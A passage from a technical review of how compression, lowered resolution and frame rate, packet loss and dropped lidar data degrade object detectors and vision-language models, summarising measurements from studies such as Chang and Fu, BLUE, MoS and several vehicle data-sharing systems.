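Operators can also save data by lowering the resolution, which discards pixels before the codec starts. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, and a distant sign 20 pixels wide shrinks to 10. The picture can then be poor even if the codec rounds very little, so QP is not a reliable guide to quality unless the resolution is also known. *JEVQA* (2026), a study of automatic quality ratings, gives the example of a 360-line video at one megabit per second, which has a low QP but looks poor on a large screen. A 2,160-line video at 40 megabits per second has a higher QP and looks good.

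Lowering the frame rate removes some frames but leaves the rest intact. A car that crosses the picture at 240 pixels per second moves 8 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second, and 24 pixels at 10. The loss of frames matters most to models that measure motion. *Latent Advection Deficit* (2026) describes a method for detecting AI-generated videos by their unnatural movement. The method's score is the chance that it ranks a random fake video above a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Stronger H.264 compression lowered the score only from 0.85 to 0.84. In a separate pilot test with 32 pairs of videos, cutting the frame rate from 30 to 10 frames per second lowered the score of the motion signal alone from 0.84 to 0.50.

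### Detail that people do not miss

To suit human eyes, JPEG encoders typically round fine patterns more heavily than coarse ones, and many store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. A nearby stop sign survives this well because its shape and colour fill many squares. A sign 12 pixels wide covers only a few squares and consists mostly of fine patterns, so the same rounding may erase it. Someone watching the traffic might not notice the loss, but a model needs those patterns to find the sign.

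Models can also react to differences between JPEG quality settings of 70 or more, which people hardly see. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared models at several of these settings on questions about markers drawn on images, and the models' ranking changed considerably from one setting to another. A few changed answers are enough to reorder models with similar scores, so this result does not mean that any model became much worse.

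### Early measurements with object detectors

For *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms* (2019), Aqqa, Mantini and Shah recorded 30 uncompressed five-minute surveillance videos at 1,080 lines and 30 frames per second. They compressed each one with H.264 in 12 ways, combining four CRF values with three bitrate limits. They then ran four detectors of the time on the videos to find people, vehicles and bags. The table shows how far mean average precision (mAP) fell with a limit of 2 megabits per second.

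| Compression | YOLOv3 | SSD512 | RetinaNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRF 29 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| CRF 35 | 22.6% | 25.5% | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| CRF 41 | 33.9% | 42.2% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| CRF 47 | 55.4% | 69.3% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

Tightening the limit to 1 megabit per second added five to eight points to the loss at CRF 29, but almost nothing at CRF 41 or 47, probably because those videos were already small enough to meet the limit.

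Aqqa and colleagues, like Ghasemi and colleagues, compared each detector's results with its own output on the best video instead of with hand-drawn boxes, so these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. A false alarm that disappeared after compression counted as a loss. Faster R-CNN may have lost more than the others partly because it had reported more doubtful objects to begin with.

Most of YOLOv3's errors were missed objects. Under the strongest compression, its mAP was 0.444. Correcting every misplaced box would have raised it only to 0.454, and also eliminating all class confusions and background false alarms would have raised it to 0.511. Compression reduced accuracy most for small objects. Between the mildest and strongest compression, average precision fell from 0.74 to 0.15 for the smallest tenth of trucks, but only from 0.92 to 0.72 for the largest tenth.

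Gandor and Nalepa compressed 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with 80 classes of object, at every JPEG quality from 100 down to 1. They tested nine detectors on the results, scoring them against boxes drawn by people. Average precision fell slowly and steadily from quality 96 to 40, then faster and faster. Objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels were hard to detect even in the original photographs, and average precision fell faster for them than for larger objects.

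With a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, precision stayed almost constant while recall fell, especially below quality 30. The detectors missed more objects, but the boxes they returned were about as reliable as before, so an operator who checks only the reported detections would not notice the problem.

The COCO photographs were already JPEG files, most of them at quality 96, so the test could not measure the effect of what the original compression had removed. Even so, the gradual loss of accuracy contrasts with Dodge and Karam's earlier result for image classifiers, whose accuracy hardly changed between quality 100 and 20. A classifier can often succeed by recognizing one large object in the middle of the picture, whereas a detector also has to find small objects.

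### Measurements with video-language models

Newer systems often send video to a general model that answers written questions about it. *MoS* measured how lower bitrates affect the accuracy of one such model, VideoLLM-Online. The test used videos encoded at five quality levels, from 1,080 lines, 30 frames per second and QP 23 down to 360 lines, 3 frames per second and QP 32. Accuracy fell by 12.1% when the bitrate was 58.4% lower, and by 26.3% when it was 75.1% lower. The test had only 50 questions, so each answer was worth two percentage points, and *MoS* does not say whether the drops are relative or in percentage points.

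Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HIMMEL*, found much more tolerance of compression when they varied the QP. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 2,700 questions in Video-MME, using 32 frames from each video. The model's accuracy hardly changed up to about QP 34, then fell.

The two results are compatible. Even the lowest quality level in the *MoS* test had a QP of 32, which Qwen2.5-VL-7B tolerated well. Lower resolution and fewer frames therefore probably caused most of the loss in that test, although the two tests used different models and questions. An operator who has to reduce data may do better by rounding more coarsely than by discarding pixels or frames, at least up to a QP in the low thirties.

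Accuracy may also remain stable under compression because a model can answer some questions without seeing the video. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) replaced the videos with a black screen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 63.0% of 600 Video-MME questions correctly with the original videos and 33.3% with the black screen.

Lee also compressed the videos with H.264. The accuracy of an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, fell only from 61.1% on the originals to 60.2% at CRF 38. Across the compression levels, 10–13% of individual answers changed at least once, but the gains and losses almost cancelled out. In a comparison that pooled three models, 18 results changed between right and wrong when the video was strongly compressed. Eleven of these (61%) involved questions that the model had answered correctly only with the video, compared with 87 of the 526 unchanged results (17%). The numbers are small,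 but they suggest that compression does more harm when the answer has to come from the picture, as it does for a traffic camera.

### Why tolerance differs

*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine vision-language models on more than a million images compressed with 11 codecs of three types. Traditional codecs such as JPEG follow fixed rules, while learned codecs use a network trained to reproduce the pixels. Generative codecs store even less and fill in plausible detail when they rebuild the image. The table shows how many points out of 100 Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost on average over a range of bitrates.

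| Codec | Reading text (OCRBench) | General questions (SEEDBench) | Objects and their relations (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG (traditional) | 33.5 | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| VTM (traditional) | 24.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| ELIC (learned) | 8.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| StableCodec (generative) | 66.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The codecs may have run at different bitrates, so comparing tasks within each row is safer than comparing codecs. Reading text suffered most with every codec because letters consist of fine strokes. StableCodec preserved the general content of a scene well, but an image with plausible detail can still contain the wrong letters. A vehicle could recognise a road sign in such an image but misread its speed limit.

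Models generally struggled below about 0.1 bits per pixel. At that rate, a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image takes up about 26 kilobytes, 1/240 the size of the raw image.

When Zhang and colleagues compared versions of InternVL3 with one, two and eight billion parameters, the larger versions did not consistently lose less performance to compression. Which model tolerated compression better also depended on the task. With JPEG, Janus-Pro-7B lost 7.2 points on SEEDBench and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 18.0. On POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture, Janus-Pro-7B lost more (22.8 points against 18.4).

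Compression lowers a model's performance partly because compressed images look different from its training images, not only because information is missing. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on for compressed images that improved performance by 10–30% without restoring any of the discarded data.

The scene also affects how much compression harms detection. Iino, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-Feature-Map Differential Coding of Surveillance Video*, compressed 27 computer-generated street videos with HEVC (H.265), the successor to H.264. Detection worsened most in videos where people were very small or blended into the background. A bitrate that works for one camera may therefore be too low for another that uses the same detection model but films objects farther away.

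### Compression for machine viewers

When a codec discards details that a model needs, engineers can design compression around the model instead. One approach keeps an ordinary codec but changes where it rounds. *Differentiable Proxy Learning for Adaptive Quantization Control in H.264 Video Coding* (2026) describes a network that chooses the QP to suit a model. For a model that labels every pixel of an image, choosing one QP per image saved 12.0% of the bitrate at equal accuracy, and choosing it region by region saved 17.1%. Training the network for a measure of human-perceived quality instead saved only 3.75% with one QP per image. Adjusting H.264 for machines apparently saves more bitrate than adjusting it further for people, although the two tests used different images.

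The section on keeping accuracy covers other designs, which send a model's internal features instead of video. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) proposes that drones send low-quality video to show where objects are, plus sharp still images of selected areas.

#### BLUE: replacing the background

*BLUE* (Baid, James and colleagues, 2026) prepares video from fixed surveillance cameras for compression by an ordinary H.265 encoder. It stores a picture of the background and, in each new frame, replaces unchanged background areas with the stored pixels, leaving moving people and vehicles as they are. Sensor noise makes even an empty street differ slightly from frame to frame, and an encoder normally uses bits to record those differences. When the background pixels are identical, it can instead record that nothing has changed, which saves data.

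The researchers, from KGraph AI Solutions, compared H.265 video with and without this step, both at a CRF of 28. One vision-language model described a single frame from each sample, and another scored the descriptions against the known events, with no indication of which version each came from.

| Video collection | Samples | Reduction in file size | Score without BLUE | Score with BLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
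| VIRAT (people and vehicles outdoors) | 227 | 60–84% | 4.59 of 10 | 4.59 of 10 |
| CHAD (unusual behaviour) | 54 | 40–55% | 4.31 of 10 | 4.26 of 10 |

BLUE may also save computing power. Frames that store only differences become very small when little happens, so a server could skip them without decoding. In CHAD, BLUE raised the share of such frames below 5 kilobytes from 1.4% to 53.2%, and Baid and colleagues estimate that the model would have to run about half as often. They did not test whether skipping frames would make the model miss events.

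Scores for some types of event changed more than the averages did. On CHAD, scores rose by about 1.0 for people lying on the floor but fell by about 1.1 for fights and 1.4 for cyclists, with only five to ten clips in each group. Scores also fell for people leaving a building or closing a car boot. The researchers suspect that brief actions near fixed objects are harder to separate from the background. If the software misclassifies part of an event as background, the server never receives that part.

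The evaluation also omits a comparison with the simplest alternative, which is to compress ordinary H.265 video to the same file size. Other models tolerated fairly strong compression, so part of the saving may be available without BLUE. The system also needs a stationary camera, and tests on single frames can't establish whether it preserves how an action unfolds over time.

#### MoS: choosing between video and text

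MoS, short for mixture-of-modality streaming, can replace some or all of the video with a written description. A small model on the camera's device describes a frame only when the picture has changed enough, which happened about once every two seconds in a tuning test. Between descriptions, the device reads the movements of the described objects from the video encoder and sends them to the server, where a language model turns them into more text.

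For each second of video, a controller chooses video, text or both, and the quality of each. It starts from a table of the accuracy, data size and computing time of every combination. Video and text travel in parallel, so the controller estimates the total delay as

delay = max(captioning time + text size ÷ bandwidth, encoding time + video size ÷ bandwidth) + time to run the server's model

In one measurement on a 4G network, encoding the video took 169 milliseconds and sending it took 482. Captioning ran in parallel and finished sooner, so it added no delay. The server's model took another 92 milliseconds and the controller took 5, bringing the total to 748, just within the limit of 800.

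The controller rules out every combination predicted to exceed the limit. If none remain, it picks the fastest. Otherwise, it picks the remaining combination with the highest value of V × accuracy − Q × delay, where V is a fixed weight and Q is a running total of recent lateness. If one answer takes 900 milliseconds, Q rises by 100, and if the next takes 750, it falls by 50. After several late answers, the controller therefore gives more weight to speed.

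The researchers compared MoS with simpler ways of mixing video and text on a 4G network, using a small computer as the camera's device.

| Method | Accuracy | Late answers | Data sent (megabits per second) | Energy on the device per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 25.4% | 10.2% | 0.03 | 10.3 joules |
| Lowest-quality video and text | 35.6% | 7.4% | 0.61 | 10.8 joules |
| Best fixed mixture | 38.9% | 14.8% | 1.46 | 11.1 joules |
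| MoS | 40.7% | 1.9% | 0.88 | 7.6 joules |

MoS was only 1.8 points more accurate than the best fixed mixture, but it gave far fewer late answers. The researchers also report accuracy 32–60% higher than that of four earlier streaming systems. The size of that gain is uncertain because the absolute figures disagree. MoS's accuracy on questions about the current scene is about 80% in the text but about 45% in a table.

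Text leaves out details that nobody knew would matter. In a separate test, accuracy on counting questions was 27.9% with video alone and 16.4% with text alone. The controller chose text alone for only 8% of questions about fine detail or lettering.

Wrong descriptions can also lower the server model's accuracy. With correct descriptions, the model reached 43.2% accuracy using video and text together, compared with 36.0% using video alone. When the researchers introduced errors into 40% of the statements, such as a wrong object or a count that was off by one, accuracy fell to 34.8%, lower than with video alone. Discarding the text whenever descriptions of neighbouring frames disagreed raised accuracy to 37.4%. This check would miss mistakes that a small model repeats in every frame.

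## Packet loss in images and video

Compressing images and video removes repetition that could help a decoder rebuild lost data. Packet loss can also make the decoder misread data that did arrive. The harm therefore depends on how many packets are lost and how much other data relies on them.

### Why packets go missing

Routers and switches keep packets in a queue until the outgoing link is free. If packets arrive faster than the link can carry them, the queue fills, and simple equipment discards every new packet until there is room. Loss can therefore rise steeply once traffic reaches the link's capacity. Chuprov and colleagues sent road videos at 50 megabits per second to a server that could receive about 1,000, while flooding the network with other packets. The network lost 1.6% of packets when total traffic was 995 megabits per second, 3.28% at 1,015, and 16.86% at 1,045.

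Radio links also lose packets without congestion. Interference, distance or movement can flip bits in a packet. The receiver checks each packet against a checksum, a short number that the sender calculated from the packet's contents. If the two do not match, the receiver normally discards the whole packet, so a single wrong bit can cause the loss of 1,400 bytes. Wi-Fi and mobile networks automatically resend many of these packets, but stop after a limited number of attempts.

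A packet can be lost even after it reaches the right computer, because the operating system discards new packets if the receiving program falls behind and the buffer fills up. Keyframes are especially at risk because many of their packets arrive at almost the same time. Chang and Fu streamed short, low-resolution clips of human actions and varied the number of packets the buffer could hold. A model named the action correctly in 64.8% of the clips with an unlimited buffer, 60.0% with room for ten packets, 46.4% with room for five, and 4.8% with room for one.

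Resending a missing packet under TCP takes time because the sender learns of the gap only from the receiver's confirmations. If a packet takes 90 milliseconds to cross the network in either direction, the replacement arrives at least 180 milliseconds later than the original would have, because the confirmation takes 90 milliseconds to reach the sender and the replacement takes another 90 to reach the receiver. TCP also passes data to the application in order, so everything after the gap has to wait. At 30 frames per second, this delays more than five frames. If the replacement is also lost, it has to be resent, which adds a further delay.

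With UDP, the application must either add its own method of resending or let the decoder deal with the gaps.

### How damage spreads between frames

An H.264 decoder usually fills a gap left by lost packets with pixels from an earlier frame or from nearby parts of the picture. Errors in these pixels can spread through every frame until the next keyframe. A gap in a keyframe therefore tends to do the most harm, because it can affect the most frames.

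The chance of avoiding all damage follows from the number of packets. If the network loses each packet independently with probability p, a packet arrives with probability 1 − p. Two packets both arrive with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and a frame of n packets arrives complete with probability

P = (1 − p)^n

Suppose a video has 30 frames per second and one keyframe per second. The keyframe takes 43 packets and each of the 29 difference frames takes 5, so one second of video takes 43 + 29 × 5 = 188 packets. At 1,400 bytes per packet, this is about 2.1 megabits per second. At a loss rate of 0.2%, the keyframe arrives complete with probability 0.998^43, or 0.92, and the whole second with probability 0.998^188, or 0.69.

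| Packet loss rate | Chance that the keyframe is complete | Chance that all 30 frames are complete | Average share of frames without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 80% |
| 1% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 34% |
| 5% | 0.11 | below 0.001 | 2% |

The last column counts a frame as undamaged only if its own packets and all earlier ones since the start of the keyframe arrived. If the encoder stored every frame whole, as MJPEG does, damage could not spread between frames, and at 1% loss, 65% of frames would be undamaged instead of 34%. But every frame would then take 43 packets, so the video would need almost seven times as much data. On a crowded link, the extra data could raise the loss rate.

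An incomplete frame can still be usable. If one of its 43 packets is missing, the damage may affect only a part of the picture that doesn't contain the stop sign. The formula gives the chance that the picture is undamaged, which is usually lower than the chance of a correct answer.

Real packet losses often come in bursts, for example while a truck blocks the signal. Engineers commonly simulate this with the Gilbert-Elliott model, in which the network switches at random between a good state and a bad one. *ScalablePromptus* (2026), a study of video streaming, sets the probability of switching from good to bad at 0.1 per step and from bad to good at 0.3. With these values, the network spends 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or a quarter, of its time in the bad state, and each bad spell lasts 3.3 steps on average.

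Bursts leave more frames intact at the same average loss rate. In a simple version of the model, every packet sent in the bad state goes missing and none in the good state does. The chance that n packets in a row all arrive is then

P = (1 − p) × (1 − g)^(n − 1)

where g is the chance that a burst begins at the next packet. If the average loss rate is 1% and a burst removes ten packets on average, g is about 0.001. The keyframe arrives complete with probability 0.95 instead of 0.65, and the whole second with probability 0.82 instead of 0.15. When a burst does occur, though, it can remove two entire difference frames or almost a quarter of a keyframe. A loss rate without information on bursts therefore says little about how often a model will receive damaged video, or how bad the damage will be.

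### Smeared and shortened video

Chang and Fu measured how packet loss affects models by streaming H.264 videos over simulated UDP links, with settings taken from measurements of real connections. The table shows results for two tasks on four of these links. For action recognition, they ran the TSN network on Kinetics-400, whose clips are usually ten seconds long. For tracking, which means following one object through a video, they ran the PrDIMP model on a different collection and scored it from 0 to 100.

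| Link | Random packet loss | Bandwidth (megabits per second) | Median length of the Kinetics-400 clips on arrival | Action recognition | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal to India, Wi-Fi | 4.77% | 0.57 | 5.8 seconds | 23.4% | 25.6 |
| Mexico to California, mobile | 0% | 2.64 | 8.4 seconds | 66.6% | 40.5 |
| Brazil to Colombia, mobile | 0% | 3.04 | 8.5 seconds | 68.6% | 48.5 |
| Within India, wired | 0% | 100.42 | 10.0 seconds | 69.4% | 62.0 |
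| No simulated limits | 0% | unlimited | 10.0 seconds | 69.4% | 61.6 |

Packet loss mainly caused smeared colours and blocky patches, while low bandwidth mainly cut off the end of the video. The Nepal link caused both. The two mobile links lost no packets at random, but some of the tracking videos sent over them still had smears, probably because the sender exceeded the bandwidth and the queue overflowed. Using UDP lowered the tracking score from 70.5 to 61.6 even without any limits.

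Like TSN, five other action-recognition models did much worse on video from the Nepal link, scoring 20.3–33.6%, compared with 60.0–78.4% on clean video. Using a larger network did not reduce the fall. An 18-layer network lost 36.1 percentage points on this link, and a 101-layer version lost 41.1.

To separate the causes, Chang and Fu also varied the packet loss rate on links without other limits.

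| Task (test videos) | 0.01% loss | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action recognition (HMDB51) | 59.7 | 59.1 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 24.6 |
| Action recognition (sample of Kinetics-400) | 67.4 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Tracking (OTB-2015) | 61.7 | 61.0 | 51.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 |
| Outlining objects (DAVIS) | 77.8 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 40.8 | 7.1 |
| Describing videos (MSR-VTT) | 41.8 | 41.8 | 40.8 | 35.5 | 30.0 |

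The rows use different measures, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. A loss rate of 0.1% did almost no harm in any row. At 1%, tracking and outlining each lost about ten points, but action recognition on HMDB51 lost only about one. HMDB51 clips are short and have only 240 lines, so their frames need few packets and are more likely to arrive complete.

The Nepal link lost 4.77% of packets, yet accuracy on Kinetics-400 was about as low there as it was with 10% loss and no other limits, so packet loss alone does not explain the result. The link's narrow bandwidth, which cut the clips short, and a queue that held only 14 packets probably caused part of the drop in accuracy.

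How much accuracy a model loses on shortened video depends on the task. When Chang and Fu kept only the first half-second of each clip, accuracy on the Kinetics-400 sample fell only from 67.2% to 56.5%, because a glimpse of a swimming pool is often enough to recognise swimming. In Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips, the course of the movement matters, for example whether an object moves left or right. On the Brazil link, which had no random loss, the median length of these clips fell from 4.2 to 0.4 seconds, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 14.6%.

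#### Scores that hide missing video

Tracking scores rose when Chang and Fu shortened the videos. The tracker PrDIMP scored 61.6 on full-length videos sent over UDP and 91.3 when only the first 0.2 seconds remained. A tracker starts with the object's correct position, the object can barely move in six frames, and the evaluation ignored the frames that never arrived. An application following a car through a junction would have lost it after 0.2 seconds, despite the high score.

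The most dramatic result in the study has a similar weakness, because it comes from a single clip, the only one in the collection that remained readable on all the links. On that clip, the score of STM, a model that outlines objects in video, fell from 96.2 to 14.0 on the Nepal link. The score averages how well the predicted outline matches the true area and the true edge. The loss-rate experiment with another outlining model supports the general finding that packet loss harms this task, but the 82-point drop could be very different with other videos.

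Chang and Fu calculated their main scores only from videos that remained readable on every link, so those scores don't count unreadable videos as errors. On the Nepal link, 1,972 of the 17,297 Kinetics-400 videos were missing after streaming. If the model did equally well on all the videos that arrived, counting the missing ones as errors would lower its accuracy from 23.4% to about 21%. For Something-Something V2, the link lost 16,310 of 24,777 videos, so counting them the same way would lower TSN's accuracy from 9.7% to about 3%.

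Scores for written descriptions barely reflect some losses of detail. On the Nepal link, the score for matching phrases in human descriptions fell only from 41.5 to 37.6, but 74.4% of the descriptions changed. In one example, a description of a man talking about a small egg became one of a man talking about "something". Some of the changes were unrelated to the network, since 48.6% of descriptions changed even without damage.

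### Road signs over a wireless network

In their test of Rekognition, Zatsarenko and colleagues sent images and video over UDP on a mobile (LTE) network built for research, where they set the packet loss rate and the receiver's buffer size. For still images of signs, they used loss rates of up to 20%. For video, they used 35 clips filmed from cars, 25 with traffic lights and 10 with road signs. They stopped at 1% loss for video because higher rates left the clips too damaged for Rekognition to process.

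| Test with Rekognition | Packet loss rate | Receiver buffer | Reported drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of signs | 1% | 128 bytes | 26% |
| Images of signs | 1% | 256 bytes | 32% |
| Images of signs | 1% | 1,024 bytes | 24% |
| Videos with traffic lights | 0.2% | 512 bytes | almost 30% |
| Videos with traffic lights | 0.2% | 1,024 bytes | 20% |
| Videos with road signs | 0.2% | 512 bytes | more than 30% |
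| Videos with road signs | 0.2% | 1,024 bytes | more than 20% |

A 0.2% packet loss harmed video about as much as a 1% loss harmed images, which is plausible given the survival formula. With the packet counts of the earlier example, a ten-second clip would contain 1,880 packets and lose about four of them at 0.2% loss. The clip would have only a 2% chance of arriving undamaged, and the damage from each gap could spread over up to a second of video.

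YOLOv7, an open detector, was slightly more robust than Rekognition on images at loss rates below 5%, but Zatsarenko and colleagues considered neither good enough to use as supplied.

A larger buffer helped with video but made no clear difference for images, where the middle size did worst. Even the largest buffer tested holds less than one ordinary packet of 1,400 bytes, whereas common operating systems often default to hundreds of thousands of bytes. The paper does not give the packet size, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the set loss rate and how much from the buffer. An ordinary receiver might do considerably better at the same loss rate.

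Chuprov and colleagues later used images from similar transmissions to test YOLOv3, an open detector from 2018. They had trained it further on undamaged photographs of signs. The table shows its average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Category | Original images | 2% packet loss | 5% packet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 84.46 | 41.38 | 30.77 |
| Traffic signs | 70.69 | 27.78 | 10.14 |

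At 2% packet loss, the detector lost about half of its score for stop signs and 61% of its score for traffic signs. The stop-sign figures look unreliable, because in the same test, adding strong noise to the images raised the score for stop signs from 84.46 to 92.57, and weaker noise raised it to 99.32. Chuprov and colleagues suggest that the noise hid unimportant features. It seems at least as likely that the stop signs were unusually few or easy to detect, since the test set had only about 320 images. Noise lowered the scores for traffic signs, as expected.

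The same paper also tested a newer detector, YOLOv8n, on 34 H.264 road videos and describes one of them in detail. With 1.6% loss, the detector found about as many objects as in the original video until roughly frame 180, and then the number dropped. With 3.28% loss, the decline began within the first 100 frames. With 16.86% loss, the detector's confidence stayed below a fifth of its original level for almost the whole video. A small loss rate can therefore leave one part of a video untouched and ruin another, which an average over the whole video would hide. Because the paper compared these results with the detector's own output on the undamaged video, they do not measure how many real objects the detector missed.

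### From under 1% to about 10%

The same group earlier set tolerance limits of below 1% packet loss for some medical images and around 10% for road images. The limits differ partly because the researchers accepted a larger drop in accuracy for road images. According to Zatsarenko and colleagues, the road models lost more than a third of their accuracy above 10% packet loss, so a smaller drop counted as tolerable. A hospital could not accept an accuracy drop of, say, 30%.

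Larger image files are also more likely to lose at least one packet. At 1% loss, an image of 10 packets arrives complete 90% of the time, and an image of 200 packets only 13%. Two studies with the same model and loss rate can therefore get very different results just because one used larger image files.

The file format determines whether the data that do arrive can still be decoded correctly. In an uncompressed image, a missing packet leaves a gap in the pixels, but the rest of the image stays correct. JPEG stores an image as a sequence of small squares, using codes of different lengths. A decoder that misses some bytes can lose track of where each code begins and misread everything that follows, unless the encoder inserted markers where decoding can restart.

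Video codecs differ in the same way. In *Towards Bitstream-corrupted Harsh Visual Understanding*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared H.264 with MJPEG by damaging files of the same clips in both formats. They flipped bits or deleted bytes instead of removing whole packets, affecting about 0.75% of all bytes at the lightest setting and about 5% at the heaviest. They then had vision-language models describe the videos and scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with reference descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.05 on damaged H.264 and 0.56 on damaged MJPEG. The other four models also did better with MJPEG, where an error can't spread to the next frame.

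When Huang and colleagues had models locate people's joints in damaged videos, however, H.264 gave better results than MJPEG in nine of ten comparisons. One network found 34% of the joints in one collection with H.264 and 22% with MJPEG. Huang and colleagues don't explain why H.264 did better here. A decoder that repeats parts of earlier H.264 frames may still show a person in roughly the right place, which would help a model locate joints more than it would help it describe an action.

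More efficient codecs can be more vulnerable to packet loss because they leave less repetition in the data. Chang and Fu repeated part of their experiment with H.265, which compresses better than H.264 and so should suit slow links. On the Brazil link, accuracy on the HMDB51 clips was 28.1% with H.265 and 43.7% with H.264. The median clip shrank to 0.07 seconds with H.265, compared with 1.38 seconds with H.264. Chang and Fu used default settings for both codecs, and better settings might reduce the difference.

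Some codecs that use neural networks have the same problem more severely. *Semantic-Aware Neural Video Codec for Error-Resilient Low-Latency Transmission* (2026) tested DCVC-RT, which decodes its data in sequence because each part helps to interpret the next. Picture quality collapsed even at low loss rates. A modified version that decodes the parts independently lost quality gradually. The test measured how closely the pixels matched the original, so the effect on a detector is unknown.

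An application's design can also affect whether packet loss degrades the images or the frame rate. In *Video QoE Metrics from Encrypted Traffic* (2025), packet loss of 5–10% made the frame rate of WhatsApp video calls lower and less steady but hardly changed the quality of individual images. A model that counts parked cars would work well on such video, but one that measures speed might not, because it needs frames at regular intervals.

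Systems tolerate packet loss best when no packet depends on another. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026) describes a drone that sends short records of events instead of video, nearly always one record per packet. A language model then answers questions about what happened. Its accuracy was 73.9% without loss and 72.2% with 40% of the packets missing. The model could answer many of the questions without the records, scoring 62.3% when it received none, so the records added 11.6 points and 40% loss removed only 1.7 of them. The result with 40% loss comes from a single random pattern of losses. The accuracy of a simpler program without a language model, averaged over 200 patterns, fell from 75.6% to 69.0%.

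Small samples add further uncertainty. With only ten road-sign videos, or one readable clip for outlining objects, a few unlucky gaps can change the result considerably. Loss of several per cent is harmful for ordinary H.264 video in all the measurements, and most show some harm at 1%, but they don't support a single safe limit for all systems.

### Lost laser-scan data

A laser scanner (lidar) measures the distance to surrounding surfaces and returns a 3D cloud of points. Vehicles can send these points to each other, so that a car can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. This data can remain usable at much higher loss rates than compressed video, because each point is meaningful on its own.

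In *VANET Meets Deep Learning*, Wang, Menkovski and colleagues (2019) trained a detector called VoxelNet on complete scans, then ran it on 1,500 scans from which they had removed points at random. With half of the points missing, average precision for easy objects fell by only about four percentage points from 83.7%. It declined quickly as more points were removed. With 90% missing, average precision for the hardest objects was 31.9%, compared with 67.2% on complete scans.

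Wang and colleagues assume that the sender uses interleaving, spreading neighbouring points over different packets. A missing packet then thins the whole cloud slightly. Without interleaving, a packet may contain all the points from one direction, and losing several in a row could remove an entire car. The researchers call their assumption the least serious condition, so the 50% tolerance is a best case.

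They also simulated traffic in Hong Kong's Mong Kok district to estimate how many packets vehicles would lose. For short safety messages, the loss rate ranged from 13% over 50 metres in light traffic to 94% over 400 metres in congestion. For complete 4-megabyte scans, it was about 90% at every power setting. If these estimates are realistic, sharing whole scans would fail in crowded streets, where hidden pedestrians are most common.

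Newer systems send much less data. In *Send Less, Perceive More*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace each small region of the scan with a number that refers to a shared list of typical patterns, which reduces one scan to about 32 kilobytes. They also hide random parts of the data during training so that the model learns to work with gaps. The table gives the average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

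| Packet loss rate | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 76.5% | 51.3% |
| 40% | 75.7% | 50.5% |
| No shared data | 48.7% | 43.6% |

In simulated traffic, the first 10% of packet loss reduced accuracy more than the next 30%. Accuracy levels off instead of falling towards zero because the receiving car always has its own scan. With 40% loss, the shared data still provided most of their benefit, raising precision by 27 points in simulated traffic and by 7 in real traffic.

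*Sparse2comm* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 5% packet loss reduced the accuracy of shared perception by nearly 37%. Many such systems send features, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates from a scan, which the receiving car combines with its own. Lost packets leave gaps in the features, which can make the combined data unlike anything in the training set.

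In *LR-V2X*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested systems with 90% of the shared features removed at random. They trained every method on complete data only. The table compares their own system, LR-V2X, which uses the receiving car's scan to help fill gaps, with four earlier systems. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on real traffic data.

| Method | Size of one message | mAP with 90% loss |
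|---|---|---|
| No shared data | none | 59.3% |
| GenComm (rebuilt for the comparison) | 128 kilobytes | 43.2% |
| CodeFilling | 128 kilobytes | 60.9% |
| V2X-ViT | 8 megabytes | 64.3% |
| F-Cooper | 8 megabytes | 65.9% |
| LR-V2X | 128 kilobytes | 66.9% |

With GenComm, the car did worse than if it had ignored the other vehicle. The other methods still benefited from the 10% of data that arrived, so the 37% drop at only 5% loss probably reflects a particular system or test rather than shared laser data in general. LR-V2X did best here, but its score had fallen from 76.2% without loss, which erased more than half of the benefit of sharing.

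The large messages tolerated loss partly because they contained so much repetition. At 90% loss, about 819 kilobytes of an 8-megabyte message still arrive, more than six times the size of a complete 128-kilobyte compact message. When Yang, Bu and colleagues reduced the larger messages to 128 kilobytes, all five methods that used them became less accurate under loss. The larger messages are hardly practical, though. *Sparse2comm* reports that a link between vehicles usually carries less than 10 megabits per second. Even at 10 megabits per second, 8 megabytes would take more than six seconds to send, and 128 kilobytes about a tenth of a second.

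## Late results from limited computing power

A model that receives a complete, sharp image can still give a wrong answer by taking too long. Latency is the time between capturing the data and producing the result. Vehicles and pedestrians keep moving during that time, so the result describes where they were when the camera captured the image. The problem is worst for accurate models on small computers, because the extra computation that makes them accurate takes time.

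### From a correct box to a missed object

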